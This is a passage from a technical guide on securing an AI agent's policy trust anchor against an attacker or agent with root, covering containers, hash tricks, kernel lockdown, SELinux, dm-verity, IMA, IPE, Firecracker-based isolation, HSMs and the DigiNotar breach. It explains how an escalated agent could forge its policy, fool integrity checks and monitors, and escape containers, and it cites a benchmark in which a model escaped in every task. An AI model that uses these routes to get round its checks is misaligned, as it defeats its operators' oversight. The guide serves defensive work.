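Suppose instead that the launcher starts the agent inside a container, while the anchor, the checking program and the launcher stay outside on the host. An agent that becomes root inside the container is guest root. It can change the container's files, including the container's `/etc`, but it cannot reach the host's `/etc/agent`. To reach the anchor, it must also escalate to host root. Marchand and colleagues make the same distinction, treating root inside the container as a common starting point for an attacker and access to the host's files as the escape.

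The kernel treats guest root as UID 0, the same as host root, unless the operator sets up a user namespace, which maps the container's accounts to different account numbers on the host. Without one, only a restricted view of the filesystem and a reduced set of capabilities limit guest root. If the operator has mounted the host's `/etc/agent` as writable in the container, guest root can overwrite the anchor. With a user namespace, guest root counts as an ordinary account outside the container, and the mode bits stop it from writing to the anchor.

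| Where the anchor and checking program are | Guest root | Host root |
|---|---|---|
| On the host, invisible from the container | Cannot reach them | Can rewrite both |
| On the host, in a directory with a writable mount in the container | Can rewrite both, unless a user namespace maps it to an ordinary account | Can rewrite both |
| Inside the container | Can rewrite both | Can rewrite both |

NemoClaw's configuration hash is inside the container, so it belongs in the last row. Guest root can make the hash file writable again, even after the start-up script has dropped CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, because it owns the file and an owner can always change a file's mode. Where NemoClaw has set the immutable flag, guest root would need a further capability to clear it. An operator who has the choice should keep the anchor and everything that uses it outside the container.

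### The limiting argument

An attacker with root on the host can access the anchor file in every row of that table. The argument that no arrangement of files can prevent this has three premises.

1. To decide whether the agent may start, the machine uses an anchor, a check and an enforcement point, each of which consists of code and data on the host.
2. Root on the host can alter any of that code and data.
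3. Anyone who can alter everything a decision depends on can determine the decision.

It follows that no file on the host can, by itself, stop root from starting the agent under a forged policy.

A protective file on the host binds root only if it keeps the agent from running under a forged policy in every state of the host's files and memory that root can bring about. No such file can do this, because root can replace the launcher with one that ignores the check, and the agent then runs under a forged policy whatever the protective file contains. Adding another file to the host doesn't prevent root from replacing the launcher.

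The third premise is close to true by definition, although it concerns what root can do, which not every intruder will manage. An attacker still has to work out which parts of the machine matter, but this is a modest obstacle because root can read all the relevant code.

The second premise is true of an ordinary Linux installation, where root can write to any file, alter the memory of other programs and often load code into the kernel. An operator can try to make it false by using kernel restrictions and virtual machines, which take away some of these powers. An operator can also try to make the first premise false by having another device or computer make part of the decision, so that part is no longer on the host.

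An attacker with root on one machine still faces limits. A substituted anchor works only on that machine, and root there can't alter copies of records that have already been sent elsewhere. The anchor file also still protects against an agent that hasn't gained root, which is the situation on most machines most of the time.

### Copies and hashes on the same host

A hidden copy of the anchor, stored under an innocent name for the checking program to compare with the original, is poor protection against an attacker with root who studies the machine. The program has to open the copy to use it, and the attacker can log every file it opens or read its code, which agents can do quickly even when the code is unfamiliar. The attacker can also replace the launcher, which makes the comparison irrelevant even if the copy is never found. Hiding a copy takes little effort, though, and may catch a careless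 intruder, such as an automated script that overwrites only the usual path.

Extra copies help only if the barriers protecting them fail independently, for instance because the copies are on different machines with different administrators. If an attacker had an independent chance *p* of getting past each of *n* barriers, the chance of altering every copy would be *p*ⁿ, which for three copies and *p* = 0.1 is one in a thousand. Copies on the same host all sit behind a single barrier, the root account, so the chance of altering all of them stays at *p* however many there are.

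Another suggestion is to store a hash of the anchor elsewhere on the host. For an anchor *A*, the hash *h* = H(*A*) reveals a change to *A* if *h* stays the same. But root can replace *A* with *A*′ and *h* with H(*A*′), and the comparison succeeds again. Hashing the hash only adds another file for root to replace. Signing *h* doesn't help, because the machine would have to store the key that verifies the signature, and root could replace that too. Compiling the hash into the checking program doesn't help either, because root can overwrite the program.

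### A checking program in its own process

A more substantial proposal moves the check into a separate process. In Fokou's design, the language model runs in an agent process that can't access files or run commands. The agent process can connect only to the model's provider and to an engine process, and it sends proposed actions to the engine. The engine passes each proposal to a validator called Shield and carries out the ones Shield allows. Shield settles clear cases with fixed rules, pattern matching and a trained classifier, and refers doubtful ones to a second language model or a human.

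Fokou calls Shield a "software trust anchor" and compares it to a hardware security module (HSM) and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which are separate devices or chips that hold keys. Strictly, Shield is a checking program and an enforcement point, and calling it an anchor blurs the difference between the check and the data it checks against. The comparison rests on the agent being unable to modify the Shield that checks it, just as software can't modify the TPM that records it.

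Fokou's tests support this, at least for the agent. Fokou bypassed the language model and sent 280 harmful actions straight to Shield, as a completely compromised agent might. The default configuration blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked all 280, but also 18 of the legitimate actions. Fokou had tested an earlier policy and closed the gaps found in it before these measurements, so Shield may do worse against new attacks.

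None of this tests Shield against root. Fokou's threat model assumes that the adversary cannot run code on the host outside the agent system or modify the engine's program file, and the paper lists the engine as a single trust anchor whose compromise would defeat the entire security model. The comparison with hardware fails here because a TPM keeps its keys outside the files and memory that root controls, while Shield is a program on the host's disk and a process in its memory, both of which root can alter. The kernel separates processes on the same machine by applying its usual rules about accounts and privileges, which give root more power than other accounts.

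Adding a second process to watch the first doesn't change this. Each can restart the other if it stops, which helps after a crash, but root can pause both before changing either.

The boundary also has a gap that doesn't involve root. Shield checks the command that runs a script but, as Fokou acknowledges, not the script's contents. If Shield approves writing a script and then running it, code that the agent wrote runs on the engine's side of the boundary. The harm this code can do depends on the rights of the account that runs it, so the separate process still needs the file permissions and sandboxing that would protect any other checking program.

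### NemoClaw's content seal

Storing a hash on the host has some value when the file it describes is inside a container. NVIDIA's preview documentation describes a content seal for NemoClaw's locked configuration. When an operator locks the configuration, NemoClaw can record SHA-256 hashes of `openclaw.json` and the other locked files in its own state on the host. A verifier later recomputes the hashes inside the container and compares them with the record.

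NVIDIA considers an attack in which someone with host root makes the configuration writable, rewrites it, then restores root ownership and mode 0444. A check of owners and modes then finds nothing wrong, but the seal still flags the file because the new contents have a different hash.

The seal works in this case because the attacker changed neither the recorded hash nor the verifier. Host root could have written the new hash into the record, or altered the verifier so that it always reports a match. NVIDIA lists the verifier as part of NemoClaw's command-line tool on the host. Operators run that tool under their own accounts, so an intruder with the operator's account could probably do the same without root. The seal is more useful against guest root, which can rewrite the configuration but can't reach the record on the host. But the verifier relies on a computation inside the container,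 so guest root must also be unable to alter the programs that perform it.

The seal also can't verify files it never recorded. Sandboxes that operators locked before NVIDIA introduced the seal have no hashes to compare, and neither do files added to the locked set after NemoClaw has taken the seal. NVIDIA advises rebuilding the sandbox to get a known-good starting point before relying on a new seal. Otherwise, if the files had already been tampered with, the new seal would record the tampered versions as valid.

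NVIDIA may have since dropped the feature. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle Control*, a later version of the page that described the lock, mentions neither the lock nor the recorded hashes. It states that NemoClaw does not make agent configuration immutable after setup.

### When the kernel returns false contents

An administrator who suspects tampering might bring an integrity checker from a clean machine, along with a trustworthy copy of the anchor's hash, and run it on the suspect host. This protects against an altered checker or an altered record of the hash, but not against an altered kernel.

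An ordinary program cannot read the disk directly. The integrity checker requests a file by name, the kernel copies the file's contents into the checker's memory, and the checker hashes whatever the kernel has supplied. Even a sound kernel often copies the contents from a cache in memory without reading the disk again. On many systems, an attacker with root can load code into the kernel that makes it give different programs different contents for the same file.

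Let *A* be the original anchor, *A*′ the attacker's replacement, and *h* = H(*A*) the administrator's reference. The altered kernel works as follows.

1. When the integrity checker reads the anchor file, the kernel returns *A*. The checker computes H(*A*), finds that it equals *h*, and reports that the file is intact.
2. When the agent's usual checking program reads the same file, the kernel returns *A*′. The program uses the attacker's key and accepts the forged policy.

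A stronger hash function would make no difference, because the attacker never needs two files with the same hash. Running more tools doesn't help much either, because directory listings, text viewers, other hashing programs and even programs that read the raw disk all get their data from the same kernel. Attackers do make mistakes, and an investigator may find that two of the kernel's interfaces return different information about a file, which is good evidence that something is wrong. Finding no such mismatch is only weak evidence that the machine is clean. To read the disk without the suspect kernel, the investigator has to start the machine from other media or examine the disk on another machine.

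Security software for agents depends on the kernel in the same way. NemoClaw can restrict a network address to a particular program, for example by allowing only `git` to connect to GitHub. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell identifies the program behind a connection by reading its path from `/proc`, tracing the process's ancestors, and computing a SHA-256 hash of each program file on first use. If someone replaces the file while the sandbox is running, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell denies the request.

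This design is sensible against a sandboxed agent, which can choose the name a program is started with but can't as easily change the path the kernel reports. However, the kernel supplies the path, the ancestors and the bytes of the file, so a compromised kernel could present any program as `git`, and OpenShell would find a matching hash.

### Projects that exclude root

A threat model lists the attackers that a system's designers intend it to resist. NemoClaw's threat model excludes attackers with root on the host, as do those of two smaller projects, grith and OpenAgentLock. grith intercepts an agent's requests to the kernel and scores them before the kernel acts. OpenAgentLock checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run and records each decision in a signed log. NVIDIA, grith's *The threat model* and OpenAgentLock's *Threat model* give similar reasons for excluding root.

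| Project | What it excludes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Compromise of host root; replacement of root-owned files in the container image | Either one already controls the sandbox's runtime |
| grith | A compromised user account; root; kernel exploits | The attacker can do whatever the user can, including stopping grith, and a kernel flaw bypasses the facilities grith relies on |
| OpenAgentLock | A compromised host | The background program, the log and the agent's own software all depend on trust in the host |

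grith's exclusion starts lowest, since an attacker with the user's ordinary account is already out of scope. NVIDIA's wording also covers part of what guest root might do, because replacing root-owned files in the image is a change inside the container.

These reasons are all versions of the limiting argument, and they are correct. If root can stop or rewrite a project's software, the project would mislead its users by promising that the software resists root. For example, OpenAgentLock's log is built to make later edits detectable, but the background program keeps its current signing key in memory, where root could read it and use it to sign false entries.

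Excluding root also lets developers concentrate on the attacks they expect. grith's formal *Threat model* rates prompt injection as the most realistic attack today. Defences against root tend to need a special kernel configuration, a virtual machine or extra hardware, which a tool installed on a laptop in a few minutes can't supply.

The case against the exclusions is that capable agents make privilege escalation part of the expected threat. An agent already runs inside the system, so the program these projects are meant to restrain may itself become root. Before such agents, a root-level attacker could reasonably be treated as an outsider who had broken in some other way and whom other defences should have stopped.

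grith's formal threat model shows the difficulty. It puts an attacker who plants instructions in a web page in scope, and a local attacker with root out of scope. If an agent follows the planted instructions, finds a flaw and becomes root, a single attack has passed from the first category to the second. grith does score attempts at privilege escalation, so it defends against the attempt and excludes only what happens after a success. That is a fair boundary if successes are rare.

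Container escapes may not stay rare. In a 2026 update to the UK AI Security Institute's container-escape benchmark, Marchand and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task, although the researchers had deliberately introduced known weaknesses in all of them. A well-maintained host should be harder to escape from, but many operators don't maintain theirs that well, and an agent can try far more configurations and commands than a human intruder would have the patience for.

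The exclusions therefore seem to describe the software correctly, but they don't seem to be enough of a plan for running it. An operator could install all three tools and still have no defense against an attacker with root, because each tool leaves that defense to the host. The operator's own threat model has to cover root compromise, starting with the assumption that after an escalation the policy, the logs and the anchor on that machine may all be false.

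## Can the kernel, a virtual machine or a separate computer hold root back?

An operator may have three ways around the limiting argument. The kernel can refuse certain requests even from root. A virtual machine can give the agent a root account that has no authority over the host. A separate computer can keep the check out of reach of every account on the agent's machine.

### Keeping root out of the kernel

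Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, spent seven years getting a feature called lockdown into the kernel. In 2020 he wrote on his blog, mjg59, that root is a privileged user but still a user, and that the boundary between root and the kernel has been very porous. Root could load a module (code that becomes part of the running kernel), write to kernel memory through a file called `/dev/mem`, or supply hardware tables that made the kernel overwrite parts of itself.

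Secure Boot protects the kernel on disk. The firmware holds a set of public keys and checks the boot loader's signature before running it, and the boot loader then checks the kernel's signature. The trust anchors are the keys in the firmware, which root can't replace just by writing a file, so root can't install an altered kernel that will start. But a signature only shows who approved a kernel, so root can still install an older signed kernel with a known flaw and restart the machine, unless a revocation list blocks that version.

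Secure Boot also does not protect a kernel that is already running. As Garrett notes, root could patch the kernel in memory and leave a program on disk that repeats the patch at every boot. Lockdown closes the interfaces that make this possible. Under lockdown, according to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, root cannot use `/dev/mem`, load modules without a valid signature, switch to an unsigned kernel without a full restart, or hibernate to an unencrypted disk, where an attacker could edit the saved kernel. The trust anchor for modules is a key stored in the kernel.

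Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops root from changing the kernel, and confidentiality mode also stops root from reading secrets in kernel memory. Garrett recommends integrity mode for general use because confidentiality mode blocks many legitimate debugging tools. Integrity mode is also enough for a trust anchor, which doesn't need to be secret.

A reader of Garrett's blog asked what good a pristine kernel does if root can still modify everything else. In the running example, root can still overwrite `/etc/agent/anchor.pub` under lockdown. But lockdown makes the kernel's output more trustworthy, because it removes the easy ways to add code that returns false file contents. The other measures that restrain root also run inside the kernel, so they depend on lockdown.

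### Access rules that bind root

Under mandatory access control, the kernel applies a central policy to every process, including those that run as root. SELinux, the best-known example on Linux, labels each process and file and allows only the accesses its policy lists. An operator could give the anchor file its own label and allow only one update program to write to it. A root shell that tried to overwrite the file would then get "permission denied", even though ordinary file permissions would have allowed the write.

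Russell Coker, an SELinux developer, demonstrated that a kernel policy can restrain root by giving the public the root password to one of his machines. In Linux Journal's *Root for All on the SE Linux Play Machine*, he explains that many people were confused about what SELinux does, and he thought a machine open to everyone would teach them well. His page for the machine, *Free root access on a SE Linux machine!*, says the aim is to show that SELinux can provide all the necessary security without Unix permissions. It also warns that running such a machine takes a lot of skill, and that anyone who has to ask whether to run one shouldn't. The demonstration is good evidence, but it doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would get past such a policy.

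Most installations are much looser than Coker's. Egts and Guglielmetti, in *Confining Users with Predefined SELinux Security Policies*, describe an older Red Hat system on which ordinary users and the first root user are unconfined until an administrator configures SELinux to confine them. An attacker who becomes root in an unconfined session can change the policy or relabel the anchor file. The kernel's policy protects that file, so the operator has to make sure that no root process the attacker can reach is allowed to change the policy.

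### One hash for a whole disk image

dm-verity, another part of the Linux kernel, protects a read-only disk image by checking each block as the kernel reads it. The operator can put the anchor file, the checking program, its libraries and the launcher on one image and protect them together.

The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 32,768 data blocks of 4,096 bytes each, or 128 MiB. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one block can hold 128 hashes. Let H(*x*) be the hash of a block *x* together with a fixed value called a salt. The operator builds a tree of hashes as follows.

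1. Hash every data block. The 32,768 hashes fill 256 hash blocks, *L*₀ to *L*₂₅₅.
2. Hash each of those blocks. The 256 hashes fill two more blocks, *M*₀ and *M*₁.
3. Hash *M*₀ and *M*₁, and put the two results in a single top block, *T*.
4. Hash *T*. The result, *r* = H(*T*), is 32 bytes long and covers the entire image.

The documentation calls *r* the root hash, but "top hash" is clearer here because *r* has nothing to do with the root account. The tree takes up 259 blocks, about 1 MiB.

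Suppose the anchor file is in data block 300. Since 300 = 2 × 128 + 44, its hash is entry 44 of *L*₂, counting from zero. When a program reads the file, the kernel checks that

- H(*B*₃₀₀) equals entry 44 of *L*₂,
- H(*L*₂) equals entry 2 of *M*₀,
- H(*M*₀) equals entry 0 of *T*, and
- H(*T*) equals *r*.

That takes four hashes over a total of 16 KiB, instead of hashing the whole 128 MiB image. An attacker who changes block 300 must also change its hash in *L*₂, then the hash of *L*₂ in *M*₀, and then the hash of *M*₀ in *T*. The hash of *T* then no longer matches *r*, so the read fails. Three levels of hash blocks can cover 128³ data blocks, or 8 GiB, and checking a block in an image that size still takes four hashes.

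The trust anchor is now *r*, the top hash, which the documentation says must be trusted because "there is no other authenticity beyond this point". The operator can put *r* on the kernel's command line (the list of settings the boot loader passes to the kernel), provided the boot process verifies that line too. Alternatively, the operator can sign *r* and have the kernel check the signature with a built-in key, which then becomes the anchor.

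Root can no longer change files on the image, even by writing directly to the disk underneath. However, root may still be able to mount a different directory over `/etc/agent`, so that the checking program finds a forged key at the usual path while the image stays intact. Root can also start the agent with a different launcher from a writable disk, because dm-verity checks the image's contents and doesn't restrict what else the machine runs.

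The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes a kernel module that can refuse to run any program that doesn't come from a verified image. If an attacker copied a new launcher into `/tmp`, the kernel wouldn't start it. IPE policies must be signed, so root can't simply load one that allows everything. The main gap is scripts. When someone passes a script to an interpreter such as Python, IPE checks only the interpreter, unless the interpreter has the kernel check the script too. A forged launcher written as a script could therefore still run.

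### Hashes and signatures on single files

The integrity measurement architecture (IMA) can check individual files on writable disks. In its appraisal mode, the kernel compares a file with a hash or signature stored alongside it and denies access if they don't match. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* explains that the hash and signature options behave very differently when a file changes.

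If the policy for stored hashes covers both reading and writing, the kernel updates a file's hash once a program has finished writing to it. When root overwrites the anchor file in the ordinary way, the kernel therefore records a valid hash for the forged key. A stored hash catches changes made while the machine was off, but it is nearly useless against root on the running system.

With a stored signature, the private key stays on another machine, so root can't produce a new signature. The kernel verifies signatures using public keys on a protected list called a keyring, which now holds the trust anchor. Root can add a key to the list only if a key the kernel already trusts has signed it. To register a new owner key, somebody must accept it in a firmware menu during the next start. The operator can also add a rule that stops programs from opening signed files for writing.

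According to *IMA Policy* in the IMA documentation, the ready-made `appraise_tcb` policy covers every file owned by root, including the anchor, but requires signatures only if the kernel was built with a particular option. Because the policy selects files by owner, a forged anchor owned by another account would seem to escape the check altogether.

Appraisal doesn't cover file names either. In an example from the IMA documentation, `mv`, the program that moves files, would still pass if it were renamed `rm`, the program that deletes them. Root could likewise replace the current anchor with an old signed one, which is the same replay problem that signed policies have.

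IPE's developers chose dm-verity over IMA for the system they first had in mind. A second page in the Linux kernel documentation, also titled *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, gives their reasons. An attacker with access to the disk while the machine is off could strip the labels that tell IMA which data files to check. A malicious disk could also supply the correct contents during IMA's check and different contents when the program runs. dm-verity resists both attacks because it checks each block when the kernel reads it, and the labels are part of the image. IMA is still more convenient when files have to change individually.

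### What a flaw, a setting or a reboot gives back

The kernel enforces all of these restrictions, so a single kernel flaw can undo them while the machine is running. *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware* (Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues, 2022) cites about 1,500 security vulnerabilities reported in Linux since 2016. Few of those would defeat lockdown, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw that would, and root can reach more of the kernel's code than an ordinary account can. According to their documentation, IPE does not cover kernel exploits, and IMA does not cover attacks that switch appraisal off in memory.

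An attacker may not need a flaw if the operator has left a setting open.

| Measure | Setting that weakens it | What a reboot can change |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | Switching it off, or accepting a new key, in the firmware menu | Loads a genuine kernel, but a program on disk may repeat the attack |
| Lockdown | A boot parameter that leaves lockdown out of the list of security modules | A mode that somebody set by hand disappears |
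| SELinux | Permissive mode, which only logs violations | Altered labels and policy files stay altered |
| dm-verity | `ignore_corruption`, which logs a mismatch but allows the read | An edited command line can supply another top hash |
| IMA appraisal | Fix mode, which stores a new hash where the old one is wrong or missing | An edited command line can select a weaker policy |
| IPE | An enforcement switch, on the command line or in a special file | The lowest permitted policy version returns to 0.0.0, so an old signed policy may load |

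The kernel's command line is a recurring problem because it is often stored in a boot loader configuration file that root can edit and Secure Boot doesn't necessarily check. An attacker with root could change the settings there and restart the machine into a correctly signed kernel with its protections turned off. The best remedy is to have the boot process verify the command line together with the kernel. The operator can also remove some of these settings when building the kernel. *Policy Syntax* in the IMA documentation, for example, describes a build option that makes enforcement IMA's only mode.

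Operators also shouldn't assume that lockdown is on. According to the Linux man-pages, it turns on automatically with Secure Boot on common processors. But Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown* says that other distributions may enable it this way and that Gentoo leaves it off by default.

These measures suit a machine whose software rarely changes. IPE's documentation recommends it for fixed-function devices such as firewalls, and says it doesn't work well with ordinary package managers. The measures are a poor fit for an agent that writes software, because much of its job is installing packages and running unsigned code.

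### Moving the agent into a virtual machine

A virtual machine lets the operator give the agent that freedom, including root, without giving it the host. The guest has its own kernel, and the processor translates every memory address the guest uses through tables that the host controls. Guest root can load any module into the guest kernel, but that code still can't address the host's memory. The host's `/etc/agent` isn't in the guest's filesystem. In a virtual machine, a kernel flaw that would let an agent escape a container gives it control of only the guest's kernel.

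For this to protect the running example, enforcement must also move out of the guest. If a program inside the guest enforces a policy that forbids certain network addresses, guest root can turn that program off. The host must therefore control the guest's disks and network connections itself.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source system built this way and released in October 2026. Each job runs in its own small virtual machine under Firecracker, a program that emulates only a few simple devices. The machine has no network card and can communicate only through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A background program on the host, the daemon, handles every exit, which Ghosh calls a door. Before anything passes, the daemon requests a decision from a separate program, the signer, which also signs a record of that decision.

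When the agent fetches a package from a site on the operator's list, its request goes over vsock to a proxy on the host. The proxy looks up the site's address, rejects it if it belongs to a private network or to the host, and requests a decision from the signer. It then connects to the address it checked, so the site's name can't resolve to a different address between the check and the connection. For a site that isn't on the list, a person on the host also has to approve the connection within two minutes.

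The guest holds only a placeholder for each password or access key, and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to the one service that should receive it. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and the signer approves or rejects each file before the daemon writes any of them to the operator's copy.

In Ghosh's threat model, everything in the guest is hostile, including its kernel and the helper program that Tracekit Box installs there. This is a better starting point than monitoring the agent from inside the guest because, as Ghosh argues, root there could kill the monitor or feed it false information. The signing key stays on the host, where the guest cannot reach it. The host also keeps the hashes that the daemon uses to check its downloaded copies of Firecracker and the guest kernel. These hashes are trust anchors in the ordinary sense.

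The evidence so far comes from scripted tests. All 13 checks on real virtualisation hardware passed, in about 28 seconds. In these checks, the guest had no network interface except its internal one, the proxy refused an address that cloud providers use to hand out credentials, and the signer blocked a command intended to kill it. Ghosh also ran 15 fuzz targets, which feed large numbers of malformed inputs to the code that reads data from the guest and other untrusted sources. They found nine faults, all since fixed. In the most serious, a specially written request could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record showed the right one.

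Ghosh reports that nobody has yet tested whether a capable agent can escape the box when told to. The existing tests show that each door works on a representative case, but they don't show that an agent searching for a gap would fail to find one. The fuzzing results add to this doubt because they revealed faults in the host's own code for reading hostile data, where an escape could well begin.

### What the guest and the host still share

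Guest and host share the same processor and memory, so their isolation depends on the host's kernel, its virtualisation code, Firecracker, the daemon and the firmware all working correctly. In Ghosh's threat model, host root is fully trusted. The first version of Tracekit Box runs Firecracker without its jailer, a wrapper that would confine Firecracker if an attacker took it over. An agent that broke out through Firecracker would have the rights of the daemon's account on the host.

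The signer used that same account in every run that Ghosh reports. A process with that account's rights could use the signing key to sign false records without being root. If the signer had its own account, only root and whoever controlled that new account could do this. A witness on another machine could also countersign the log at intervals, which would expose later attempts to rewrite the part it had already signed. Tracekit Box can't yet run the signer on another machine.

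The agent's work can also harm the host without an escape. If a developer accepts a patch and runs the program in it, the agent's code runs on the host with the developer's rights. Tracekit Box requires explicit consent for changes to files that start automatic jobs, but it can't make ordinary source code safe to run. In Ghosh's example for GitHub, the job that runs the agent's code holds no secrets, and a separate job that runs none of that code can write to the repository. An operator whose host holds an anchor file should test the agent's patches in another virtual machine.

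Confidential virtual machines, which shield a guest from its host, address the reverse problem and don't protect a host from a hostile guest.

### Putting the check on another computer

A separate computer doesn't share a processor or kernel with the agent's machine, but it can hold root back only if it controls something the agent needs. If it just verifies the policy and sends "yes" or "no" to a launcher on the agent's machine, an attacker with root there can ignore the answer. If it holds the agent's credentials or its only route to the network, the attacker can't obtain them by editing local files. The attacker can still run anything on the agent's machine, but the second machine controls what has an effect elsewhere.

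Yao and colleagues apply physical separation inside a single smartphone that has to run a banking program or control an insulin pump alongside untrusted software. They call an owner's trust in a component strong if the component must withstand hostile inputs, and weak if it only has to work correctly when nobody is attacking it. An operating system needs strong trust if it is shared with malicious programs, but only weak trust if it serves one program and starts from a clean state.

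They then ask how little an owner would need to trust in the best case, a machine that runs only one security-critical program. The processor, memory and devices need only weak trust, because no hostile program shares them. The program itself still needs strong trust, because it receives inputs, such as network messages, that an attacker may have written. So does the root of trust, the hardware and start-up code that shows a remote party what the machine has loaded, because an attacker who controls the rest of the machine may attack it to falsify that evidence.

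The first half of the argument is hard to refute. A checking program on a separate computer still has to read policies and signatures that an attacker may have supplied, and a flaw in how it reads them could give the attacker control. The second half assumes that someone needs proof from a distance. An operator who installs the second computer by hand and keeps it in a locked room has less need for such proof, though the computer's start-up code still has to work.

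To get near this minimum, Yao and colleagues gave each part of their prototype its own processor and memory. Ordinary software runs on the main processor. Seven small processors handle sensitive programs, input and output devices, and resource sharing, and they communicate only through hardware message queues. A sensitive program can take exclusive control of a device for a limited time, verify that nobody else has access, and have the device reset before and after use. The design adds a few components that must be strongly trusted, including the queues, but these are simple enough that the researchers could prove properties of them mathematically. On a machine built this way, an agent could have root on the main processor while the checking program and its anchor were on one of the small ones.

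The researchers estimate that the extra hardware would add 1 to 2 per cent to a modern phone chip. The effect on speed is larger. A sensitive program took 2.37 seconds to read a 1 MB file, hash it and send the result, compared with 0.23 seconds for a similar program on the main processor. Ordinary software also lost access to storage for about 2.6 seconds while a sensitive program was using it. The prototype ran on a slow reprogrammable chip, so a finished product should be faster. Even the measured delay would be acceptable for a check that runs once when an agent starts. The threat model excludes physical attacks.

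### Choosing between them

An attacker who already has root where the agent runs faces a different obstacle under each option.

| Option | What the attacker must break next | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict root on the same host | The kernel, or an unverified boot setting | New software needs signing or a rebuilt image, and some debugging tools stop working |
| Put the agent in a virtual machine | Firecracker or a similar program, the host's kernel, or host code that reads the guest's data | Every exit needs a rule; Tracekit Box has no graphics processors and supports only web traffic |
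| Put the check on a separate computer | The program that reads requests there, or its administrator's credentials | A second machine to buy, update and guard, and slower access to anything the two share |

A separate computer can easily fail to hold root back if an administrator logs in to both computers with the same password or key, because an attacker who steals it from one can use it on the other.

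For most agents, the virtual machine looks like the best place to start, since it restricts the agent's ordinary work least. An operator can also combine it with the kernel restrictions. With the agent's packages and unsigned code inside the guest, the host needs only a small, stable set of programs, which the operator can put on a dm-verity image under Secure Boot and lockdown without restricting the agent. An attacker who escaped from the guest and became root on the host would still need a kernel flaw or an open setting to alter the files on that image. Stopping that attacker from using a different launcher would also require IPE or a strict SELinux policy.

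## What does a hardware security module protect, and what does it leave open?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small separate computer that stores private keys and uses them on request without releasing them. A program on the host sends it data and gets back a signature. Certificate authorities, banks and cloud providers use HSMs for keys whose theft would be very hard to recover from.

In the running example, the operator's private key is on an offline computer and the agent's machine holds only a public key, so an HSM on the agent's machine would have no secret to protect for the anchor. But an operator who signs policies several times a day might prefer to keep the private key in an HSM attached to a networked server. The agent's machine may also hold other private keys, such as those the agent uses to log in to other services.

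### Keys that stay inside the device

An HSM generates a key pair internally and releases only the public key. The program on the host receives a handle, a number that refers to the private key without revealing it. To get a signature on a policy *P*, the program usually sends the handle and the hash H(*P*). The HSM computes the signature in its own memory and returns it. Sending only the hash saves time, but the HSM never receives the policy itself.

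A key is non-exportable if no command makes the module output it unencrypted. The owner can often make an encrypted backup that only another module from the same set can open, so a non-exportable key may exist in more than one place.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip on a computer's main board, or a firmware component that does the same job. It has very little storage, so it usually leaves private keys on the host's disk, encrypted under a key that stays inside the TPM. When a program needs a signature, it loads the encrypted key into the TPM, which decrypts it internally. Root can copy the encrypted file, but no other TPM can decrypt it. Root can also delete the file, which stops the signing.

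A secure element is a tamper-resistant chip found in bank cards, phones and hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys). It typically stores a few keys and may require a PIN before using them.

Sambrook's Aalto University poster, *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, proposes the same protection for agents. A server stands between the agent and a hardware keystore. The agent can request a signature but can't read, copy or export the key. Sambrook says this eliminates key theft by design.

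### When a key gets out anyway

That claim holds only if the device's settings, firmware and hardware are all sound. One known mistake in the settings is to let a key *k* leave the device encrypted under a wrapping key *w*, while also letting the host use *w* for ordinary decryption. The host requests *c* = Enc(*w*, *k*), then submits *c* as if it were a message, and receives Dec(*w*, *c*) = *k*. The device permits both commands, so an attacker with root access can steal the key without a firmware flaw. The owner can prevent this by forbidding the export of *k* or by allowing *w* to be used only for wrapping keys.

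Other failures come from the manufacturer. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips, including some TPMs, generated RSA keys. The keys were so predictable that an attacker could compute certain private keys from the public ones. TPM-FAIL (2019) recovered private keys from two types of TPM by measuring how long each signature took. The same year, researchers at the hardware wallet maker Ledger showed that an attacker could use malformed commands to take over one manufacturer's HSM and extract its secrets.

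An attacker with root on the host can send commands to the module and time its replies, so attacks that need only this access may be possible remotely. Opening the chip, reading signals from its wiring or disturbing its power supply requires physical access, which root alone doesn't give. The owner's main defence against firmware flaws is to install the manufacturer's updates, which the device should accept only with a valid signature.

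### Root can still request signatures

Even a hardware security module that works correctly will often sign whatever an attacker with root access sends it. Many modules require a PIN or password, but a program that signs unattended has to supply it itself, so the attacker can find it in a file or in the program's memory. The attacker can also send requests through a session the program has already opened.

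An attacker who copies a key can sign on their own machine for as long as anyone accepts the key. If the attacker can instead only send requests to a device that makes *r* signatures a second, they get at most *r* × *t* signatures in *t* seconds, and none after the operator shuts them out. This is an improvement, but signatures the attacker has already obtained continue to verify, and one is enough if it is on a policy that opens the whole network to the agent.

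### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signatures web browsers accepted as proof of a website's identity. It kept its private signing keys in HSMs in a physically secured room. Even so, an intruder obtained at least 531 rogue certificates, as *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report for the Dutch government, describes (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

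An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, tunnelled through other machines, and on 1 July reached the servers that ran the certificate authority software. The intruder had full administrative rights there, equivalent to root on a Unix-like system. After some failed attempts, the intruder created the first rogue certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar's staff used a smartcard to activate a private key in an HSM. But some keys were always active, because the CA servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. An intruder who controlled one of those servers could use its active keys to sign certificates without a smartcard. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse only for the CAs on one server, used for retail payments, because the smartcard for those CAs had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion. DigiNotar had no records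 of when staff had used the other cards.

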